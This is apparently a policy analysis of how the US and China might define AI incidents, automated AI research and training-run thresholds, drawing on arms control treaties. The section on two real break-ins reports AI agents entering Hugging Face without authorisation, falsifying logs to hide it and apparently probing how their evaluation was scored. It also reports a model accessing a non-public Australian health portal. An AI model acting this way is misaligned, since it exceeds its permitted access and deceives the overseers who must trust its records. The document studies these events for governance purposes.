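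Agents' network traffic is even harder to read. Most of it probably stays inside the developer's own data centres, and the rest is usually encrypted. Public code gives some information about agents in general. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's coding assistant accounted for 4.5 percent of public contributions on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. But those contributions are mostly to customers' projects, and no developer puts its training software there.

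Published models show research progress only after a delay. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's evidence included test scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen. Anthropic had earlier published an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher partly because it included unreleased models. A rival could test each new release itself, but by then the research would be months old, and a state that wanted to hide its progress could publish less.

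Internal logs would settle whether a company has automated its AI research, because they show which agent proposed a change, who approved it, how often people stepped in, and whether the change went into the next model. Spies might obtain some of these logs. Hendrycks and colleagues think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and Anthropic built its index partly from Slack. Stolen records would help a government reach its own conclusion, but it could seldom show them to the other side without revealing how it got them. Arnold adds that the same access would let the government steal the research.

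Voluntary access has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap". Such redactions are meant to keep this information from readers like rival governments. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share some measurements only with auditors or governments. This might work within one country, but it leaves open who could receive the measurements on behalf of both Washington and Beijing.

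Even with full access to data and interviews, METR could only estimate the speedup at between 1.3 and 3, a range that extends far below and far above Anthropic's threshold. Logs are much better evidence of who did the work than of how much faster it went, so two states that want a definition inspectors can apply would do better to base it on human decisions than on speed.

Outside signs can support only a small part of such a definition. Rivals could use them to rule out some suspects, since a state without many advanced chips can't run tens of thousands of research agents and the experiments they need. A sudden change, such as a large new data centre with no obvious customers, could also give rivals a reason to ask questions. But MAIM's red line depends on the difference between levels 4 and 5 on Epoch's scale, and laboratories at those two levels could have the same buildings, power bills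 and staff.

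## Defining an AI incident that rivals must report

A government can rarely see how far a rival has automated its research, but it may well notice the rival's AI agents in its own hospitals or power companies. It would want to know quickly whether somebody had sent them. The United States and China could use the channel for AI incidents they agreed on in September 2026 to ask and answer that question, but neither government has published a definition of an incident.

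### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint text. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the talks led to the two presidents' agreement later that year on human control of nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years.

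Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese announcement did not explain what the talks would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. When reporters asked Trump what guardrails he had discussed with Xi, he replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

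The first round took place in September, more than two months later than Bessent had suggested. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held it under their existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the delegations, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The officials who would build a warning system for AI accidents were therefore also negotiating tariffs.

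On 24 September, while Xi was in Washington, Trump said that China shared his opposition to AI guardrails. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Two days later, Xinhua announced the incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

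In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said each side would use the channel to warn the other promptly about "serious" incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This was narrower than the September announcements, which did not specify that incidents had to be serious. An intrusion that damaged nothing could be an AI incident without being a serious one, so the two governments could already disagree about whether the channel covers it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of which incidents qualify, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert.

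The Shenzhen summit of 18–19 November did not answer these questions. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but Washington had not yet published its own, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump said that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a journalist asked what that meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

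Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", reversing what he had said in September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. The two governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November.

### Seven questions for a definition

Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that an "incident" might be, for example, a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. The Straits Times published his comments before the Shenzhen summit. Whichever events the two governments choose, they would have to settle at least seven questions about them.

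| Question | Narrow answer | Broad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accident or attack? | Only behaviour that nobody intended | Any harmful event involving AI, whatever its cause |
| Harm or near miss? | Deaths, injuries or large losses | Also attempts that safeguards stopped |
| Whose system? | Models that a government or its companies operate | Any model developed in the country, whoever runs it |
| Whose territory? | Computers in the other state | Computers anywhere |
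| How soon? | Once investigators know the cause | Within a fixed time of discovery |
| Who decides? | The government that owes the warning | Also the government that suffered the event |
| What must it disclose? | That the event was not deliberate | Also the model, the method and the systems affected |

A broader definition of a reportable incident is not always better. Anthropic's monitors alone blocked roughly 21,000 of its agents' decisions in August, and probably few of those were dangerous. If each counted as a near miss, a serious warning could easily get lost among them.

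Ownership is unclear when anyone can download a model. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American bank, Washington could reasonably call this an incident involving Chinese AI, while Beijing could reply that the developer had no control over the model once it was public. EconoTimes paraphrases Bessent's promise as covering incidents that involve a government's own models, which allows both readings.

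Disclosure is difficult because the evidence that would reassure a rival is also sensitive. To show that an intrusion was an accident, a government might have to hand over the agents' instructions and a record of how they got in. That record, like the results of a capability test, would also show how good the model is at hacking. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but its survival would depend on how the two sides protect such information.

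### Four proposals

Triolo gives the most specific trigger for a report. He expects that one government would notify the other when an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first need rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing these reports with each other and employ technical staff to handle them.

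Existing domestic rules would fit together badly. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to a state agency rather than the federal government. New York's law will allow 72 hours. China's network security rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within an hour.

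These rules also apply to different parties, since California's cover the company that built the AI and China's cover the owner of the affected network. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, the company could report it to Beijing within an hour or two, well before the American developer's legal deadline. Many intrusions would not have to be reported under California's law, because most of its reporting categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

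Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. This test would produce few warnings and would be easy for officials on both sides to understand. But a warning could come too late, because by the time a hospital has closed, the other government may already have decided that it is under attack.

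Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She would want both leaders told quickly about any incident that touched nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Governments can admit to accidents more easily than to attacks, so a channel that covered attacks might mostly carry accusations. Bessent has already publicly accused China of having "dangerous" models that attackers use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

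Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a government think tank in Beijing, favours common risk terms and several levels of response instead of one red line. Chinese law already sorts domestic disasters and accidents into four grades. Levels would let technical staff exchange minor warnings routinely and save calls between leaders for emergencies. However, the two governments would have to define several boundaries instead of one, and each would have a reason to put its own accidents in a lower grade than its rival would.

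Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports mutual reporting of safety incidents but writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. This political condition affects all four proposals. An agreed definition would meet her objection, but Bessent's description of the channel would not if he added "serious" on his own.

### Two real break-ins

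The first test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers worldwide, including Chinese developers. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

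The second case began in June 2026, when an OpenAI model, also during internal training and evaluation, entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the intrusion only months later.

Neither case involved China, so the table adds a hypothetical one in which the model entered a similar portal belonging to the Chinese government.

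| Proposal | Hugging Face | Australian portal | Similar Chinese portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorized access by an autonomous agent in either country | Warning | No warning, because Australia is neither country | Warning |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Probably no warning | No warning | No warning |
| Sisson: accident or unexpected behaviour in AI research | Covered | Covered | Covered |
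| Liu: several levels of response | Depends on the levels | Depends on the levels | Depends on the levels |

Read literally, Triolo's wording would have required Washington to tell Beijing that one American company's agents had broken into another American company. That would be an odd requirement, though Chinese developers who keep their models on Hugging Face might have wanted to know. Neither his wording nor any other arrangement limited to two states would have helped Australia. Sisson's first category covers all three cases, but it has no minimum severity, so the two governments would need a separate rule for deciding which research accidents to report.

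Chan's test fails in the hypothetical Chinese case. Chinese officials who found an American program inside a government health system would probably treat it as espionage, even if it had damaged nothing. A definition based on harm therefore leaves out harmless intrusions that a rival could misread.

The Hugging Face case also shows when a warning could have arrived. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The table compares three deadlines.

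| Rule | Latest date for a warning | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours from the start of the attack | 14 July | 1 |
| 72 hours from the developer's discovery | 23 July | 10 |
| 15 days from the developer's discovery | 4 August | 22 |

OpenAI could not have met the earliest deadline, because on 14 July it did not know that its agents were responsible. The later deadlines are feasible but could come too late in a crisis. For the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery, an American official could not honestly have told Beijing that an American company had caused the break-in by accident. The falsified logs would have made matters worse, because investigators normally see attempts to hide an intrusion as a sign that a person planned it.

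When a reporting deadline starts at discovery, the date of any warning about the Australian portal depends on when OpenAI noticed the intrusion. If the company found out only weeks afterwards, even a strict 72-hour rule would have let those weeks pass without a warning. Such a deadline also gives developers less reason to look for incidents. Regulators could start the deadline when the developer should have known, though lawyers could argue for years about when that was, or they could require developers to monitor their agents closely.

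### Rules for incidents at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in May 1972, after years of near collisions between their warships. The agreement doesn't define "incident". It requires crews to keep clear of each other's ships and forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. It also requires the two navies to exchange information, through naval attachés, about collisions, incidents that caused damage, and "other incidents at sea". The navies met every year to go through complaints.

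This open wording was workable because both crews were usually present and could see which ship had done what. An AI agent that arrives through a chain of rented servers does not show who sent it, so the victim may know only that somebody broke in.

The American and Chinese militaries have a similar arrangement for encounters at sea and in the air. They held a round of these talks in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They reviewed how each side had applied the rules during the year and chose topics for 2027. Annual reviews would also suit AI incidents, since the cases will change quickly. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and the talks did not resume until 2024. An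 AI channel that depends on trade negotiations could stop just as suddenly, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### How the 1971 agreement named its triggers

The closer precedent for an AI warning is the agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. It names the events that oblige one government to contact the other:

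1. An accidental, unauthorized or "any other unexplained incident" that involves the possible detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war.
2. The detection of unidentified objects by a missile warning system, or signs of interference with such a system, if this could create the same risk.
3. A planned missile launch that will go beyond the launching state's territory in the direction of the other state.

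Each side must warn the other immediately in the first two cases and before the launch in the third. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side may inform the other or ask it for information. The agreement made the hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, the main channel for urgent messages.

The word "unexplained" means that a government has to report an event even if it doesn't yet know whether the event was an accident. It therefore can't use a continuing investigation as a reason for silence, which solves the problem seen in the Hugging Face case. The test of "risk of nuclear war" also differs from Chan's test of harm. A false radar signal that hurts nobody might have to be reported, even though a missile that explodes in its own silo and kills its crew might not.

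Under the second trigger, a state that detects something odd must report it, even if it has done nothing itself. In an AI version, a Chinese ministry that found unknown agents in its network would have to tell Washington at once, and Washington could ask American developers to check their own systems. Such a message might have shortened OpenAI's search in July 2026, since the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Governments might resist this duty because reporting an intrusion reveals that they have noticed it, and their security services may prefer to watch the intruder in secret.

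The agreement was weak because each government judged for itself whether an event could create a risk of war. On 9 November 1979, a training program on American warning computers made it look as though a Soviet missile attack had begun. Officers recognized the mistake within minutes, but American interceptor aircraft had already taken off. The Soviet leadership learned of it from the press, and Brezhnev complained to President Carter. American officials could argue that they had nothing to report, because no real object had appeared on their warning systems and the danger had passed quickly.

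A definition covering any intrusion that a rival "could mistake for an attack" would have the same weakness, because the state whose agents broke in would have to guess how its rival would see the intrusion. Triolo's trigger leaves less to judgement, since investigators can usually establish whether an agent entered a system without permission. But it would also cover many trivial cases. Liu's levels could separate these from the dangerous ones if the two governments agreed on where each level begins.

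## Drafting a definition that can be checked and amended

Deciding where a level begins is a drafting problem, whether the levels are for the severity of AI incidents or the size of training runs. Arms control negotiators worked on such problems for decades, and drafters of an AI agreement could reuse most of their techniques.

### Fixing the meaning

When a definition uses an observable proxy, inspectors do not have to judge an owner's intentions. During the START I talks, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about when an aircraft was "not equipped" for a kind of weapon. According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, they rejected a Soviet reading of the phrase and agreed that a government's word was not enough, and that distinguishing features of the aircraft must confirm that it was not equipped.

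A treaty can settle familiar cases in advance by naming examples, as SALT II did with bombers. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a "covered chip cluster" by a formula, roughly any linked set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. It then lists machines that qualify, including an American Nvidia server and the Chinese CloudMatrix 384. An official who misread the formula could catch the mistake by checking their reading against a listed machine they know.

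Lists go out of date, so drafters also need a rule for new types. Under START I, either side could ask the treaty's commission whether a new weapon was a "new kind of strategic offensive arm", even if its owner had not announced it as one, but this was only a right to raise the question. Scher and colleagues instead propose putting the burden on the inventor. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so a new method would be forbidden until it was added.

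Explicit exclusions keep a definition from catching things that neither side fears. SALT II left out 177 old American launchers that were partly dismantled. An exclusion without a limit can become a loophole, though, and START often capped its exclusions. It let the United States keep up to four engineering models of missile silos at a repair base in Utah. It counted the Soviet SS-11 missile as carrying one warhead, although some carried three that could not be aimed separately, and it barred the Soviet Union from testing the missile with more than three.

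Each side also needs an authentic text in its own language. SALT II's English and Russian versions were equally authentic, so neither government could dismiss the other's version as a poor translation. The Vienna Convention presumes that a term means the same in each authentic text and, if a difference remains, calls for the meaning that best reconciles them. Drafters of an agreement on AI "clusters" that used the Chinese word *jiqun* would still have to specify whether it meant servers or drones, because the word can refer to either.

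### How the Soviet Union came to declare its forces

Two governments that share a definition can still have different counts of what it covers. SALT I froze the building of land-based missile launchers but did not list how many each side had. Soviet negotiators discussed their own forces using American estimates, and a Soviet general reportedly asked the Americans not to go into details about those forces in front of his civilian colleagues.

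The Americans pressed for an agreed data base in SALT II because equal ceilings and required cuts make little sense without an agreed starting count. The Soviets gave way during the talks, and their chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, reportedly told his American counterpart, Paul Warnke, that they had just repealed 400 years of Russian history.

The declarations of June 1979 gave only totals for each category, most of which American satellites could already estimate. They were useful mainly because each government had vouched for figures that the other could compare with its own observations. The two sides also promised to report changes at every regular session of their joint commission. START I went much further, with a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams. Rivals starting to declare AI chips could also begin with totals, though totals alone would help inspectors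 very little.

### Keeping a definition current

Technical details change faster than legislatures ratify treaties, so drafters put them in an annex or leave them to a joint body. START's negotiators wrote no procedure for eliminating a bomber without a tail, such as the American B-2, so they agreed that neither side would eliminate one under the treaty's procedures until the treaty's joint commission had written the rules. An AI agreement could handle the list of covered chips and the method of counting operations the same way.

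A non-circumvention clause bars a state from doing through others what it may not do itself. SALT II's version covered evasion "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". Such broad wording can threaten legitimate cooperation with allies. START banned the transfer of strategic arms to third states but exempted existing arrangements, namely American sales of Trident missiles to Britain. The American delegation promised that any missile launched from American soil would count as American, and the Soviet chief negotiator said he was satisfied.

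A review date makes governments revisit a definition even when nobody has complained. SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985, and the parties hoped to replace it well before then. Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years. If training efficiency triples each year, then by the first conference a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the agreement began (3³ = 27). An AI agreement would need to review its numerical limits much more often than every three years.

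### The commissions

The Standing Consultative Commission, a joint American and Soviet body, met in private at least twice a year. Its jobs under SALT II included discussing ambiguous situations, agreeing on how to dismantle weapons, maintaining the database and considering amendments. Neither side had to supply more information than it wished.

An early dispute arose over a phrase that the 1972 treaty on missile defences left undefined. The treaty forbade both sides to test air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning as a defence against ballistic missiles. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw a radar from the Soviet SA-5 air-defence system tracking ballistic missiles in flight, and the United States raised this in the commission in 1975. The Soviet side denied testing the radar in an ABM mode, but the activity stopped soon afterwards. In 1978 the two sides agreed on a secret statement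 of what the phrase covered.

Privacy helped, because the Soviet Union could stop without admitting a violation. The commission could do much less when a government would not give way. The United States complained in 1983 about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which Moscow said was for tracking objects in space. Moscow did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

START I created the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which could discuss possible new kinds of weapon and doubtful cases such as bombers stationed abroad. The parties accepted that a clarification might include a visit, even though the treaty gave no right to one. A commission for AI would have to work faster. Scher and colleagues propose giving an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain.

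### The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues use many of these devices in their draft, which also shows where the devices are hard to apply. It defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. The draft therefore has the parties presume that unauthorized AI development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. The IAEA's phrase "for purposes unknown" works in the same way.

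The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". (Gradient-based training, the usual kind today, repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whatever direction reduces the model's errors.) The draft bans training above its strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP before starting, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.

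A technical body would propose changes to these thresholds. Its director could make urgent changes at once, but they would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved them. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto a change. The two could also amend the treaty itself by agreement, while other members could only make recommendations.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It also makes them harder to tighten, since a government that benefits from an outdated limit could keep it by withholding consent.

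### What inspectors could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate two tasks: confirming that declared computing was what its owner claimed, and making sure that no large undeclared computing exists. They describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the traffic between chips
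- sensors that measure signs such as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The three that rely on people could start soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. The three technical ones still need substantial research, and until then a determined state could probably get around them.

Chip declarations put an upper limit on what a site could train. Inspectors can count the chips, install cameras and restrict the connections between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to anything outside it. The slow links could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in a big training run.

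Inspectors can then use usage records to check what the chips did. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the owner lists every job, inspectors rerun some of them to check the list, and the owner shows that too little chip time remains for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 35 percent utilization. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a forbidden run would need only 3.7 percent of that, so the owner would have to account for more than 96 percent of the site's work. The owner could leave over a third unexplained under a limit of 10²⁵. To rerun the jobs, inspectors would also need a data centre that both governments trust.

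| Term | What declarations and inspections can show | What usage records can add | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The most a site could have done | The total for each declared run | Runs on hidden chips |
| Frontier model, defined by ability | Little | Which model a run produced | What the model can do |
| Automated AI research | Whether there are enough chips for many agents | How much computing went to agents and experiments | Who made the decisions |
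| AI incident | Almost nothing | Which agents were active at the time | Intent, and agents running elsewhere |

Automated research is especially hard to check for because much of it consists of running existing models. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

### Secrets in the definition

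A precise description of a forbidden technique may teach it to others. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into training methods designed to evade the compute limits. A rule this general reveals little about the methods, but researchers may not know whether it covers their work. A detailed list would make that clear, but anyone who read it would also learn which ideas were worth trying.

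The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all information about making atomic weapons unless the government released it, so nobody had to publish a list of secrets. The approved list of training methods works in much the same way, since it names only what is allowed.

Under an approved list, a developer who wanted to use a new method in a monitored run would have to show its code to inspectors from both countries. The inspectors could not take copies, but they could remember what they read, and the technical body would pass everything it received to both governments. This would discourage research into new methods. That would suit Scher and colleagues, who want to halt such research anyway, but governments that wanted only to limit the largest runs might refuse to join on these terms. Baker and colleagues hope that devices vetted by both sides could eventually compare a site's activity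 with its declaration without revealing the code.

A proposed threshold can also reveal a state's plans. If one government insists on a limit of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the other may infer that it has a run planned just below that figure. Negotiators can avoid much of this by choosing round powers of ten and justifying them with published models, as Scher and colleagues did.

### A sample clause and four cases

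The clause below combines these devices for the term "large training run". The numbers are illustrative.

1. A large training run is any computation, by any method, that changes an AI model's parameters and brings the model's total above 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. The total includes all earlier computation that produced those parameters, whoever performed it. Computations that exchange parameters or updates count as one run, wherever they take place.
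3. The run that produced Llama 3.1 405B was a large training run. Those that produced DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were not.
4. Running a model without changing its parameters is not training. Models that only forecast the weather are exempt up to 10²⁶ FLOP.
5. Neither Party may evade this clause through another state, a company or rented computers.
6. Every 90 days, each Party declares the number, type and location of its AI chips, and every run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
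7. An annex lists the chips and explains how to count operations. A joint commission may change the annex if both Parties agree, and must discuss any new training method that either Party raises.
8. The commission reviews the limit every year. If it cannot agree on a figure, the limit falls by half.
9. The Chinese and English texts are equally authentic.

The three named models are public, so listing them reveals no secrets. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, and Scher and colleagues cite estimates of 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Under the eighth paragraph, a government cannot preserve an outdated limit by refusing to discuss it. The drawback is that inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

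Suppose a developer splits a run among ten sites with 1,000 H100s each. Together they could reach 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, while no single site would exceed 2.7 × 10²⁴. The second paragraph counts this as one large run. If the developer has declared the sites, inspectors could notice the traffic between them. If it has not, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that the sites would be hard to identify by satellite, because a site of that size uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A developer could still avoid the clause by training ten specialist models that never exchange parameters and writing a program that sends each question to the right one. Each model would count separately, however capable the combination was.

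A run abroad is harder to check than to define. If an American company rents chips in a third country, the first paragraph covers the run and the fifth makes Washington responsible for it. But the sixth requires each government to declare "its" chips, and Washington could argue that these belong to someone else. The drafters could fix this by also requiring each government to declare chips that its companies use in other countries. They could not give inspectors a right to enter the third country, because it is not a party to the agreement. Scher and colleagues instead propose a rule that would normally bar sales of AI chips to states outside the agreement.

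The third case is a run that is mostly post-training. A developer that takes a published model with a total of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 3 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning reaches 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the clause applies. But the clause would also wrongly treat a student's slight adjustment of Llama 3.1 405B on a rented server as a large training run, because that model is already over the limit. The clause needs an exemption for small additions, for example up to 10²³ FLOP a year for each developer, borrowing the draft treaty's limit on post-training. Counting by the year would stop a developer from making a large change through many small runs.

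A new training method could avoid the limit in two ways. First, it might not count as training. Under the fourth paragraph, an AI system that improves by keeping notes on its past work, with its parameters unchanged, is not training. Second, a method that does change the parameters is covered, but it may need far less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. After another advance of that size, a run of about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match one at the limit (10²⁵ ÷ 7.2), yet it would appear in the declarations as an ordinary medium-sized run. The other government could raise the new method in the commission only if it knew about it.

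## Constructive ambiguity or precision

The sample clause is meant to settle hard cases before they arise. Negotiators sometimes leave a term undefined on purpose instead, as the drafters of the NPT did with "nuclear weapon". Governments that make threats also often prefer not to say exactly what would lead them to act. Supporters and critics of MAIM disagree about whether a red line for AI could work if it were left vague.

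### Four ways to leave a meaning open

Constructive ambiguity is wording that parties deliberately leave open so they can all accept the same text. In November 1967, after the Six-Day War, UN Security Council Resolution 242 called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has no "the" before "territories", so Israel could read the phrase to mean some of the land, while Arab governments read it to mean all of it. A resolution that spelled out either meaning would probably have failed.

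Strategic ambiguity means leaving a rival unsure where one's red line is or how one would respond, and a state can practise it alone. Israel, for example, has a policy of "nuclear ambiguity" (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira 2026, *Nuclear Testing*). It neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so an enemy planning an invasion has to allow for a nuclear response that Israel has never openly threatened.

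Ordinary vagueness is unplanned imprecision. On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant warheads or the missiles that carry them. His energy secretary said a few days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Almost a year later the administration had not explained the order, according to a speech by Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

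Silence means leaving a subject out altogether. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) contains no ban on preparing for a test. The official American commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, explains that negotiators rejected such a ban as unnecessary, too difficult to define and too costly to verify. Omitting a subject can be less ambiguous than using a vague word. Under the CTBT, a state may clearly drill shafts at its test site without breaking the treaty.

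### The undefined explosion in the test-ban treaty

The CTBT, as reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The nine include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. All five nuclear powers in the NPT have nevertheless declared voluntary moratoria on testing.

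American officials decided at the start of the talks that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. Weapons laboratories do many things that release nuclear energy without setting off a bomb. For example, lasers compress tiny pellets of fuel until the atoms fuse, and scientists crush plutonium with chemical explosives to study how it behaves. A technical definition would have had to distinguish this work from the smallest possible nuclear explosion.

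The five nuclear powers explained the term in speeches instead. China's negotiator, Sha Zukang, said in March 1996 that the treaty would ban test explosions "without any threshold", according to Kimball. The US State Department says the ban covers any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of fissions sets off a larger one. This zero-yield standard allows subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out, but forbids hydronuclear tests, which become slightly supercritical and may release less energy than the chemical explosive that starts them.

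Sceptics doubt that speeches are enough. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, objects that the treaty never defines what it bans. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that zero yield is more a political distinction than a technical one, because it is hard to tell a reaction that dies out from one that sustains itself.

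This caused confusion in 2019, when American intelligence officials announced that Russia had conducted tests that "created nuclear yield", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* recounts. Subcritical experiments also release a little nuclear energy, so the phrase did not make clear whether Russia had broken the standard. The United States later specified that it meant supercritical experiments.

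In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020, and of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons of TNT. China called the charge "completely groundless" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the world for nuclear tests, had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart on the day of the alleged test. Its network can identify nuclear tests only from about 500 tonnes upwards, and these events were far smaller. Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute the accusation, and CSIS found no sign of a test in satellite images.

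The United States believes that China hid the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Liang cites an American scientific report which found that a cavity in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons.

CSIS attributes the difficulty of judging China's conduct partly to the lack of an agreed definition of a nuclear test. The lack of a definition matters for the very smallest tests, but an explosion of hundreds of tons would violate the test ban under any interpretation. Washington and Beijing disagree about whether an explosion took place, and the on-site inspections that might settle the question cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

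The dispute has still had consequences. Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said that a country that keeps to zero yield while its rivals test lives at an "intolerable disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2026). In August he used the suspected Chinese testing to justify preparations for American tests, according to *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026).

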